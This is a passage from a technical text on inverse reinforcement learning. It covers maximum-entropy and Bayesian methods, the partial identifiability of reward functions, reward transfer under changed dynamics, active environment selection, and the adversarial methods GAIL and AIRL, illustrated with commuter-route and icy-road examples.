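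The weights from step 2 only describe how the expert still differs from the policies on the list, so reading them as the expert's preferences can mislead. Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm in a driving simulator, on several styles of driving that one of them demonstrated for two minutes each. In one style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The learned policy also spent all its time in the middle lane. Its weights were 0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left and −0.51 for the right, although nothing in the style made the right lane worse than the left.

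### The least committed explanation

Feature matching does not determine which of the matching policies to use. Ng and Russell's conditions assume an optimal expert, so they can't explain why the driver takes A seven times as often as C.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both problems by modelling a probability distribution P(ζ) over whole paths ζ. They chose the distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), from the many that match the expert's average feature counts. This distribution spreads probability as evenly as those counts allow, so it adds no preference that they don't require.

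The form of the distribution follows from a short calculation. Let f(ζ) be the feature counts of a path and f̃ the expert's average. We maximise the entropy subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1. With Lagrange multipliers θ and η for the two constraints, setting the derivative for each path to zero gives

−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ · f(ζ) + η = 0,

and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f(ζ)) over all paths. The multipliers θ act as reward weights. Two paths with the same total reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

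With minutes as the only feature, the maximum-entropy distribution is A on 63% of days, B on 30% and C on 7%, which again averages 32.5 minutes. The weight is about −0.15 per minute. The distribution's entropy is 0.83, compared with 0.80 for the driver's actual split of 70%, 20% and 10%, and 0.69 for alternating between A and B. It doesn't reproduce the driver's split because minutes alone can't account for it.

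To find θ, the learner maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. The average log-likelihood is θ · f̃ − log Z(θ), and the derivative of log Z(θ) is the model's own average feature count, so the gradient is

f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ),

the expert's feature counts minus the model's. With a weight of zero, the model takes each route a third of the time and averages 36.7 minutes. The gradient is 32.5 − 36.7 = −4.2, so the learner lowers the weight on minutes and tries again. When the environment involves no chance, the likelihood has no false peaks to get stuck on. At the top, the feature counts match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies here too.

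### Boltzmann rationality

The formula for P(ζ) amounts to a claim about people, known as Boltzmann rationality. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each option with probability proportional to

exp(value / σ),

so better options are more likely but worse ones still occur. The noise scale σ sets how much worse options suffer. With σ close to zero the person nearly always picks the best option, and with a very large σ the choice is almost random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, report that this approach had mostly replaced the maximum-margin methods. They add that it can fail when people deviate from rationality in systematic ways, since repeating a mistake makes it look like a preference.

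The results also depend on whether the options are whole paths or single actions. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good paths lead from one place to another, and two of them share their first stretch. If the traveller is Boltzmann-rational over whole paths, each path has a probability of one third. Some earlier models applied the rule to single actions instead, valuing each action by the best path that followed it. The path that branches off alone then gets a probability of one half, and the other two get one quarter each, merely because of where the roads fork.

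Counting whole paths also inflates the share of a route that has several variants. Suppose route C splits to pass either side of a park and then rejoins, with the same reward on both sides. The model now counts two paths instead of one, so C's total share rises from 10% to about 18% even though the rewards are unchanged.

### When outcomes are uncertain

A path in an environment with random outcomes depends partly on choice and partly on luck. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues handled this with an approximation that multiplies exp(reward) by the probability of the outcomes along the path, assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour. When that assumption is false, the approximation can be badly wrong, because it gives more weight to an action's lucky outcomes than a sensible person would.

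Consider a choice between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that pays 5 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. The gamble is worse on average, with an expected reward of −0.4. Under the approximation its weight is

0.1 × exp(5) + 0.9 × exp(−1) ≈ 15.2,

against a weight of 1 for the certain option, so the model predicts that the person gambles 94% of the time. A learner fitting this model to someone who usually declined such gambles would have to distort the rewards to explain it.

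Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2009), in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, extended the approach to random dynamics, and a version based on causal entropy followed in 2010. Causal entropy counts only the uncertainty in each action, given what the person knows when taking it, and leaves out the randomness of the environment. The resulting policy averages over luck first and applies the exponential afterwards. Rawat and Rust give the equations in a form that economists share:

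- Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)
- V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / σ), summing over the actions
- π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / σ), summing over the actions a′

With σ = 1, the gamble now has a weight of exp(−0.4) ≈ 0.67, and the model predicts that the person takes it 40% of the time. The equations also give each of the three equal paths a probability of one third, because the logarithm in the second line adds log 2 to the value of the stretch that leads to two paths.

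### Fitting the driver's three routes

To explain the driver's percentages exactly, give each route its own reward instead of a price per minute. Boltzmann rationality implies

r(A) − r(B) = σ ln(p(A) / p(B)).

With σ = 1, the gap between A and B is ln 3.5 = 1.25, and the gap between B and C is ln 2 = 0.69. Every row below predicts 70%, 20% and 10% for A, B and C.

| Assumed noise σ | r(A) | r(B) | r(C) |
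|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.25 | −1.95 |
| 1 | 10 | 8.75 | 8.05 |
| 2 | 0 | −2.51 | −3.89 |

The second row adds 10 to every reward. The driver takes exactly one route each morning, so the addition doesn't affect the choice, and we can't tell from the percentages whether the driver enjoys the commute or dreads it. The third row assumes twice the noise, which doubles both gaps. A driver who cares twice as much but chooses twice as noisily would produce the same percentages as the original driver.

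Some quantities stay the same under these changes. If A and B differ only in time, each extra minute lowers the reward by 1.25 / 5 = 0.25. C takes ten minutes longer than B, so on time alone its reward should be 2.5 lower, but it is only 0.69 lower. Something about C, perhaps the river, adds the other 1.81, which is worth about seven minutes of driving. Those seven minutes stay the same if we double the noise.

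It does depend on the features, though. If only A charges a toll and the driver minds paying it, then part of A's advantage in time goes to offset the toll. A minute must then cost more than 0.25, and the river is worth somewhere between seven and ten minutes. The percentages can't narrow this down, because three routes supply only two gaps and there are now three weights to find. (The next section gives a full account of what behaviour leaves undetermined.)

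### A distribution over rewards

The methods so far return one reward, with no indication of how many others would have done nearly as well. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the expert keeps returning to a state from which chance leads to one of three states. A high reward in any of the three would explain the behaviour. They therefore computed a probability for every reward function, using Bayes' rule:

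P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × Π P(a | s, R).

The prior P(R) is the learner's belief about the reward before seeing the expert's behaviour. The product runs over the recorded actions, each treated as Boltzmann-rational with respect to its optimal value, Q\*(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. The parameter α, equal to 1/σ, represents the learner's confidence in the expert's choices.

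Suppose the learner has watched the driver for 100 mornings and started with no prior information about the gaps. With σ = 1, there is a 95% probability that the gap between A and B lies between about 0.8 and 1.7. The range for B and C runs from about −0.1 to 1.5, so the driver may still like C as much as B. After 10,000 mornings with the same percentages, both ranges would be a tenth as wide. The overall level of the rewards would be as uncertain as before the first morning, because the driver's choices depend only on the gaps, and any estimate of the level would come from the prior.

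A prior can encode knowledge about the reward. If most states probably have no reward, for example, a Laplace distribution is a reasonable choice because it peaks sharply at zero. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the most probable reward under this prior is the one that Ng and Russell's algorithm selects, provided the expert is optimal and the learner knows the whole policy. The penalty λ in the linear program therefore plays the same role as a prior belief that rewards are sparse.

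The most probable reward can be a poor summary when several quite different ones are plausible. For a machine that has to act, Ramachandran and Amir showed that the best policy is the one that is optimal for the average reward. The return of any fixed policy is linear in the reward, so its return under the average reward equals its average return over all the candidates. (This assumes that the machine won't learn anything more about the reward while it acts.)

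They tested the method on random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated expert had stopped learning before it reached the best policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The average reward from the Bayesian method was closer to the true reward than the one from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and it led to better policies. But the true rewards in these tests came from a known random process, and neither expert had the kind of consistent bias that people have.

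### A planning problem inside every update

The commuter's rewards are quick to compute because each morning involves one decision. When decisions follow one another, the learner has to work out how a person with a given reward would behave before it can compare that behaviour with the demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm solves a reinforcement learning problem in every iteration. Maximum-entropy learning needs two passes through the environment for every gradient step. The first works backwards from the end to find the probability of each action, and the second works forwards to find how often the model visits each state. The Bayesian method needs the optimal values for every reward it considers, and it may consider thousands of rewards.

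According to Rawat and Rust, one standard planning method takes about |A| × |S|² operations per sweep, for |A| actions and |S| states. With 10,000 states and 5 actions, each sweep takes 500 million operations. Each sweep multiplies the error by γ, so with γ = 0.99 the planner needs about 460 sweeps to cut the error to a hundredth of its starting value, and 1,000 updates of the reward would take around 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. A fast computer can manage that, but a robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, and dividing each into only ten levels produces 10¹⁴ states, far too many for even one sweep.

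Ramachandran and Amir reduced the computation with a procedure called PolicyWalk, which moves through the space of rewards in small random steps and keeps the current optimal policy. A small change in the reward often leaves that policy optimal. When it doesn't, a few rounds of improvement, starting from the old policy, are usually enough. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces ValueWalk, an algorithm that instead moves through the space of optimal values and derives the reward from them. This takes much less computation than planning because the reward of an action is its value minus the discounted value of what follows.

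Both procedures still need to know or estimate the dynamics. *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) points out that this is a particular obstacle for real robots, because engineers often don't know the robot's dynamics and finding a good policy is hard even when the reward is given. If the robot has to learn each policy by trial and error, every reward update requires another round of physical trials. This is the main reason later methods improve the reward and the policy together, without fully solving the planning problem after each update.

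## How much of the reward does behaviour reveal?

Many reward functions would fit the expert's behaviour perfectly even if the learner had unlimited computing time and enough data to know the exact probability of every action in every state. This holds even if the learner also knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the correct behavioural model, which links the expert's reward function to what the expert does. A reward function is partially identifiable when perfect data narrow it to a set of possible functions rather than a single one.

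Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the learner will use the reward. If every reward that fits the data leads to the same decision, the learner can use any of them. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) used this idea to compare sources of data, such as demonstrations and comparisons of trajectories, with the tasks a learned reward might serve. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out which rewards fit the data under each of the three behavioural models most common in inverse reinforcement learning. They then asked what happens when the learner uses the reward in a different environment.

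### Rewards that rank every policy alike

The reward, written R(s, a, s′), can depend on the state, the action and the next state. Three kinds of change to R preserve the ranking of policies.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. All returns grow by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

Potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, takes any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and changes the reward to

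R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return, the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each step's positive term cancels the next step's negative term, leaving only −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount.

For example, let Φ be 100 in one village and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.9. Driving into the village then adds 90 to the reward, and driving out subtracts 100. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 90 and cancels the gain. Adding a constant to every reward is also potential shaping, with the same potential in every state.

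S′-redistribution moves reward among the possible next states of an action without changing the action's expected reward. Suppose a driver approaching a junction on a damp road can brake late or slow down early. Braking late stops the car 90% of the time, and the car slides the other 10%. Compare two reward functions:

- The stopping reward gives 1 for a stop and 0 for a slide.
- The sliding reward gives 0 for a stop and 9 for a slide.

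Braking is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the stopping reward and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 under the sliding reward. If slowing early is worth 0.8 under both, a driver with either reward prefers braking by the same margin.

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment if and only if some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other.

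### Why noisy choices tell more than perfect ones

Boltzmann-rational behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. So does behaviour under the maximum causal entropy model from the previous section, in which the expert also gets a bonus for varied actions. If the learner doesn't know how noisy the expert is, it can't determine the scale of the reward either. These ambiguities don't affect the ranking of policies, so a learner that stays in the same environment can safely use any reward that fits the behaviour.

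Optimal behaviour reveals much less about the reward. A commuter who takes route A every day prefers A to B and C, but this choice doesn't show whether they prefer B to C. Skalse and Abate show that in every environment with more than one state or more than two actions, some pairs of rewards have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently.

Ties make the reward even harder to identify. If A and B are equally good and the commuter always takes A out of habit, the learner can't tell the tie from a preference for A. The all-zero reward from the previous section fits this behaviour too. The learner can rule out these rewards only by assuming that an indifferent commuter would use all the equally good routes.

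| Expert's behaviour | Best policies | Ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy | Known | Known |
| Optimal, using every tied best action | Known | Almost never known |
| Optimal, using only some tied best actions | Not always known | Almost never known |

Noise helps because, under these models, the frequency of an inferior choice measures how inferior it is. If a commuter takes route B twice as often as route C, the learner can infer which route the commuter prefers and by how much. Cao and colleagues count the unknowns that remain. With n states and k actions, there are n × k expected rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy provides only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknowns. With 10 states and 5 actions, the learner has 40 independent numbers from which to find 50 rewards.

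The 10 missing numbers are the values of the states. For any choice of values V, the reward

r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

reproduces the observed policy exactly, where σ is the noise scale. The expert's behaviour shows how good each action is overall, but not how much of that comes from the immediate reward and how much from where the action leads.

Setting V to zero everywhere gives r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s), so the log-probabilities of a perfect clone, scaled by σ, are a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly. This solution attributes every choice to immediate reward. Cao and colleagues remark that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly treat the demonstrator as short-sighted in this way.

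The advantage of noisy choices depends on the assumption that people make large mistakes less often than small ones, at a rate the learner knows. People who err systematically break that assumption. Using the advantage may also take far more data than anyone will collect. If σ is 0.1 and C is worse than A by 1, the commuter takes C about once for every 22,000 times they take A, or about once in 60 years of daily trips.

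### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

To judge how serious the remaining ambiguity is, we need a distance between reward functions. The straight-line distance between lists of rewards is misleading. It puts a reward function far from the same function multiplied by 1,000, although both rank all policies the same way. It also puts a very small reward function close to its negative, which reverses the ranking.

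Skalse and Abate use a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). Their standard version has three steps:

1. For each reward, find the smallest reward that differs from it only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution.
2. Rescale the result to length 1, unless it is zero.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

A STARC distance of 0 means that the rewards rank all policies identically, and a distance of 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. The distance also bounds regret. If it is small, switching to a policy that looks better under the learned reward can lose only a small share of the range between the best and worst returns under the true reward. If it is large, some such switch loses a large share. Any other distance that bounds regret in both these ways agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

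The distance depends on the dynamics and the discount factor, because these determine which rewards are equivalent. On the damp road, the distance between the stopping and sliding rewards is 0.

### When the road changes

Now suppose the road freezes and the car slides half the time. Braking is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 under the stopping reward and 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 under the sliding reward, while slowing early is still worth 0.8. The driver should now slow early under the stopping reward and brake under the sliding reward. The distance between the two rewards rises from 0 to 1.

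Even noisy choices on the damp road can't distinguish the stopping reward from the sliding reward. With σ = 1, a Boltzmann-rational driver brakes there 52% of the time under either reward. On the icy road, the driver brakes 43% of the time under the stopping reward and 98% under the sliding reward.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects every behavioural model that S′-redistribution leaves unchanged, including all three standard ones. After any change in the dynamics, however small and even if it affects only one state, the learned reward may have different best policies from the true one. Whatever policy the learner observed, the rewards that fit it also include pairs whose distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to 1, so the learner may have chosen one of a pair when the other is the true reward.

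A tiny change can do so much damage because nothing limits the size of the rewards. A reward of 3 for a stop and −18 for a slide also makes braking worth 0.9 on the damp road. If the chance of a slide rises from 10% to 11%, the value of braking falls to 0.69 under this reward, and slowing early becomes the better choice. Under the sliding reward, the value of braking rises to 0.99.

A change in the discount factor causes the same problem through potential shaping, unless actions never affect the next state. In the village example, the 90 added on entry and the 100 subtracted on exit cancel when γ is 0.9. If γ is 0.95, a trip through the village loses 5, and if γ is 0.8, it gains 10. With a potential of 100,000 instead of 100, the loss becomes 5,000 and the gain 10,000, which would outweigh any ordinary reason for choosing a route.

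These results are a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, because a main reason for wanting the reward was to transfer it to new situations. Some kinds of transfer are still safe. Suppose the expert chooses noisily in the way the learner assumes, and the authorities add a toll of known size, on the same scale as the reward. Two rewards that differed only by shaping and redistribution still differ only in that way after we subtract the toll from both, so they predict the same response. Closing a route is like charging a toll that nobody would pay, so the learner can also predict how the commuter will choose between B and C when roadworks close A. Its predictions can fail when an action starts to lead somewhere else, or to the same places with different probabilities.

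### How much does common sense rule out?

The theorems describe the worst case. An engineer would reject the reward that favours sliding into a junction, knowing that drivers don't enjoy it. But that knowledge comes from outside the demonstrations, and the engineer has to build it into the method.

Limiting the size of rewards helps when the chance of sliding changes only slightly. Suppose the rewards for stopping and sliding must both lie between 0 and 1. If the chance of sliding rises to 11%, braking is still the better choice under every reward that fits the damp road. But at 50%, braking could be worth anything from 0.5 to 0.94, so the learner can't tell whether to brake.

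Another option is to let the reward depend only on the state and the action, as many papers do. Redistribution alone then can't change the reward, and Skalse and Abate note that their theorems about changed dynamics no longer apply as stated. But this restriction helps less than it appears to. If braking earns 0.9 whatever happens next, the learner will value it just as highly on ice. If the car's slide is instead a state with its own reward, the ambiguity returns one step later, because shaping and redistribution can still be combined.

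### Watching on a second road

The direct remedy is to watch the same driver in different conditions. If x is the reward for a stop, y is the reward for a slide, and the 0.8 for slowing early is taken as given, then the driver's behaviour on the damp road implies that 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.9. If the driver brakes 43% of the time on the icy road, braking is worth 0.5 there, so 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5. The only solution to both equations is x = 1 and y = 0.

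Cao and colleagues prove a general version for experts with a known level of noise. Two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant if their dynamics or discount factors differ in a suitable way and the same reward applies in both. If the driver cares about different things in winter, there may be no single reward that fits the behaviour in both environments, which would show that an assumption was wrong.

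Observing an expert who faces a deadline can sometimes replace observing the expert in a second environment. The last choice before the deadline depends only on the immediate reward and the known final payoff, while earlier choices also depend on later rewards. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which the change in behaviour as the deadline approaches determines the reward up to a constant, as long as the reward doesn't change over time.

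With real data, the two environments should be very different. Suppose the true gap between x and y is 1, and the learner sees 10,000 approaches to the junction on each road. If slides happen 10% of the time on one road and 50% on the other, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.07. If the second road has slides only 11% of the time, the standard error is about 2.8. The theorem covers both cases, but the second pair of roads is nearly useless for estimating the gap. Cao and colleagues make the same point in terms of how well conditioned the equations are.

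### Choosing what to watch

If the learner can choose the environments, even an expert who never makes a mistake can reveal the whole reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate ambiguity that no experiment can remove, such as the units of the reward, from ambiguity that remains only because the learner has seen too few environments. They then give a procedure for removing the latter when each state has its own reward:

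1. Offer the expert direct choices between pairs of states. Each environment can test many pairs at once and halve the number of candidates, so the best and worst states soon emerge.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states.
3. Adjust the odds of each gamble until the expert is close to indifferent. Those odds give the state's reward on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

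With 1,000 states, about 27 environments are enough to find every reward to within 0.01. The gambles show how large the gaps are, just as noise does for a Boltzmann-rational expert.

Amin and Singh acknowledge that nobody can redesign the world this freely, so they also studied a learner that can only add walls to a maze. An animal that always walks to square x may also like square y on the way. If a new wall takes y off the shortest path, the learner can see whether the animal makes a detour for it. Amin and Singh ran simulations on a 10-by-10 grid where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. When the learner used a single maze, the largest error in any square's estimated value averaged more than 5, even with the best combination of maze and settings they tried.

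When the choice of environments is limited, their method picks, in each round, the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of rewards that fit the expert's behaviour. The number of environments it needs is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible strategy's. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to resolve the ambiguity, and aims to generalise to new tasks. Most earlier work instead tried to reproduce good behaviour in the environments where the expert had already acted.

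In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) present a more recent method for settings where demonstrations are hard to obtain, such as a laboratory that can easily change the friction or mass of an object but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. The learner first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until its estimate of the reward is reliable enough to guide the choice of environment. It then requests demonstrations in the environment that would most improve its estimate of the most uncertain parts of the reward.

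An environment is informative about part of the reward if a small change in that part would noticeably change the expert's behaviour there. After n rounds, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, and this rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

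The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows the expert's noise level. If the noise level is wrong, an extra error remains. Error also remains in environments outside the available set when they depend on parts of the reward that no available environment reveals. Researchers can add icy roads to a driving simulator, but they can't rearrange a person's life to learn what that person values.

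### Filling the gap with assumptions

Economists can seldom choose the environment either. Rawat and Rust describe identification as a problem shared by economics and inverse reinforcement learning. Economists often solve it with an anchor, fixing the payoff of one action in every state in advance.

The formula for r(s, a) shows why this works. An anchor gives one equation for each of the n unknown state values, and these equations have exactly one solution. In Rust's model of the Madison buses, for example, the anchor is the assumption that replacing an engine costs the same whatever its mileage. If worn engines fetched less as scrap, replacement would cost more at high mileage, and the estimated running costs would wrongly include the difference. With a flexible enough running cost, the model would still fit Zurcher's decisions as well as a correct one, so the mistake couldn't be detected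 from the data. Predictions about a known tax on replacement would still be right, but predictions about buses that cover more miles each month might not be.

The alternative is to keep the whole set of rewards that fit. Kim and colleagues, whose method allows for imperfect demonstrators, show that a new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if it takes actions no earlier demonstrator took and its stated shortfall from the best policy is small enough. If the demonstrators are varied enough, the truly best policy is at least nearly optimal under every reward left in the set, even if no demonstrator came close to it.

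However, all of these demonstrators act in the same environment, and the constraints concern only their returns there, so more demonstrators on the damp road could never separate the stopping reward from the sliding reward. A car that keeps the whole set of possible rewards can still detect when they disagree about braking. If rewards for stopping and sliding must lie between 0 and 1, every reward in the set favours braking when slides rise to 11%, so the car can safely brake. At 50% the rewards disagree, so the car needs either more evidence about the driver or a rule for acting cautiously without it.

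## How can a reward and a policy be learned together?

The classical algorithms solve a whole reinforcement learning problem after every change to the reward. The later methods generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) and IQ-Learn avoid this, which made inverse reinforcement learning practical with neural networks. All three compare the expert's states and actions with the learner's.

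### Where a policy spends its time

The comparison uses the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where the sum runs over the time steps t. The factor 1 − γ makes the numbers add up to 1.

Suppose two cloned drivers each slip out of the lane on 1% of the steps they spend in it, while the expert never leaves it. One clone steers back at the next step, and the other stays on the shoulder. Both have the same behaviour cloning loss, because they make the same errors in the states that the expert visits. With γ = 0.99, however, the shoulder accounts for about 1% of the first clone's occupancy and about 50% of the second's.

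A policy's expected return is the sum of its occupancy measure ρ(s, a) times the reward r(s, a) over all state–action pairs, divided by 1 − γ. A learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure therefore earns the same expected return as the expert, whatever the reward is. Matching occupancy measures is Abbeel and Ng's feature matching with a separate feature for every pair.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning amounts to the same kind of matching. It looks for the reward r that maximises

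(the expert's return) − (the highest sum of return and entropy that any policy can reach) − ψ(r),

where ψ is a penalty that the engineer chooses to rule out extreme rewards. If reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for that reward, with the same entropy bonus, the result is the policy that minimises

d(ρ_π, ρ_E) − H(π).

Here ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of the learner and the expert, H is the policy's entropy, and ψ determines how d measures the difference. With no penalty, the two occupancy measures match exactly.

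To see why, consider finding the highest-entropy policy whose occupancy equals the expert's at every state-action pair. Each pair adds a constraint with its own Lagrange multiplier, and these multipliers are the rewards. The weights θ in the maximum-entropy method were also Lagrange multipliers. The classical algorithms search for the multipliers, but an engineer who only wants the policy can reduce the difference d directly.

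Exact matching would be a mistake with limited data, because most state–action pairs never appear in the demonstrations and the learner would have to avoid them all. Ho and Ermon therefore chose a penalty that makes d the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a smooth measure of how much two distributions differ. A classifier can estimate this divergence from samples.

### Rewarding the learner for passing as the expert

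In GAIL, that classifier is a discriminator, a neural network trained to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. Let D(s, a) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the expert. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its states and actions.
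2. Adjust the discriminator to raise D on the expert's pairs and lower it on the learner's.
3. Use −log(1 − D(s, a)) as the reward and take one reinforcement learning step, with a limit on how far the policy can move.

For a fixed policy, the best discriminator maximises ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D) at each pair, which gives

D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π).

If we ignore actions, D for the clone that stays on the shoulder is 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, in the lane and 0 on the shoulder. Each step in the lane therefore earns a reward of about 1.1, and each step on the shoulder earns nothing. The policy can learn by trial and error to steer back into the lane, although no demonstration shows how.

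Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. The experts were programs trained on the true reward, and each demonstration contained about 50 state–action pairs. The table gives average scores for some of the tasks.

| Task | Demonstrations | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
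| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11 | −67 | −4 |

The exception was Reacher, where GAIL with four demonstrations did worse than a random policy, which scored −43. GAIL also needed a lot of practice. On Humanoid, the smallest dataset had about 4,000 state–action pairs from the expert, and the learner generated 75 million of its own. Ho and Ermon acknowledge that this is comparable to the practice needed to train the expert from the true reward.

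If training succeeds completely, ρ_π equals ρ_E and D is 1/2 wherever the expert and the learner go. Once the learner takes routes A, B and C on 70%, 20% and 10% of days, as the commuter does, the discriminator gives each route 0.5 and each earns a reward of 0.69. Every policy is optimal under that reward, so the reward can't be used to train a new driver. In states that neither the expert nor the learner visits, the comparison doesn't determine D.

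### A discriminator that leaves a reward behind

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem by giving the discriminator a fixed form:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)).

The program already has the learner's probability π(a | s), so it trains only f. D still ends at 1/2, but exp f must now equal the expert's probability of the action. For the commuter, f ends at log 0.7, log 0.2 and log 0.1, or −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. The gaps between these values, 1.25 and 0.69, are the same ones that Boltzmann rationality gave earlier with a noise scale of 1.

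In longer tasks, this f is the short-sighted reward from the previous section, which explains every choice by immediate reward. Fu and colleagues show the danger with an example. From a starting state, action a leads to a good state and action b to a bad one. A learner can explain the expert's choice of a by giving the action itself a reward of 1. If the two actions' effects are then swapped, this reward still favours a, which now leads to the bad state.

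AIRL therefore splits f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g is the reward to keep. The function h is a potential, as in potential shaping, and it absorbs the value of the states to which actions lead. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant under these conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the current state.
- Each action has a single, certain outcome.
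- The dynamics are decomposable. Two states count as linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of such links must connect all states.
- Training reaches the exact optimum for an expert who acts as the maximum causal entropy model assumes.

At that optimum, f equals r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where V gives the true state values. Setting the two expressions for f equal shows that h(s′) − V(s′) depends only on s, so it is the same for every state that can follow s. The chains of links then make this difference the same for all states, so g can differ from r only by a constant.

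A knight's moves on a chessboard violate the decomposability condition, because the knight always moves to a square of the opposite colour. Adding 1 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 1/γ from the reward of every black square therefore does not change its choices. If a new rule let the knight stay put, a learner with the altered reward might wait on a white square just to collect the added reward.

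These conditions explain how AIRL avoids Skalse and Abate's result that a learned reward can fail after any change in the dynamics. Their proof moves reward among an action's possible next states, or gives arbitrary rewards to transitions that never happen in the original environment. The first method fails when each action has only one possible next state, because errors in the reward can't average out. A state-only reward blocks the second, since a new transition between familiar states has no unknown reward. AIRL therefore relies on assumptions that the demonstrations can't confirm. Its theorem doesn't cover the damp road, where braking sometimes ends in a slide, or a driver who dislikes the act of braking itself.

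Decomposability does not guarantee that the reward can be recovered when outcomes are random. Cao and colleagues give the example of an environment with only one action, in which any state can follow any other. It is decomposable, but the expert has no choices, so watching the expert reveals nothing about the reward. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a condition on the rank of the transition matrix. The one-action environment also satisfies this condition, so the condition doesn't guarantee recovery either.

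The requirement for an exact optimum is also hard to meet, and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that AIRL has no general guarantee of reaching it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied learning from two experts in different environments. They showed that conditions sufficient for the learned reward to transfer when the learner knows the experts' policies exactly are not sufficient when it has only a finite set of demonstrations.

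### Does the recovered reward transfer?

Fu and colleagues first tried AIRL on small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where only one state gave a reward. The state-only version recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on it was optimal after they changed the dynamics. A version whose reward also depended on the action did only slightly better than choosing actions at random. The theorem doesn't cover this test, because the outcomes were random. But by the count in the previous section, the expert's policy supplied 16 × 3 = 48 independent numbers, and there were only 16 rewards to find.

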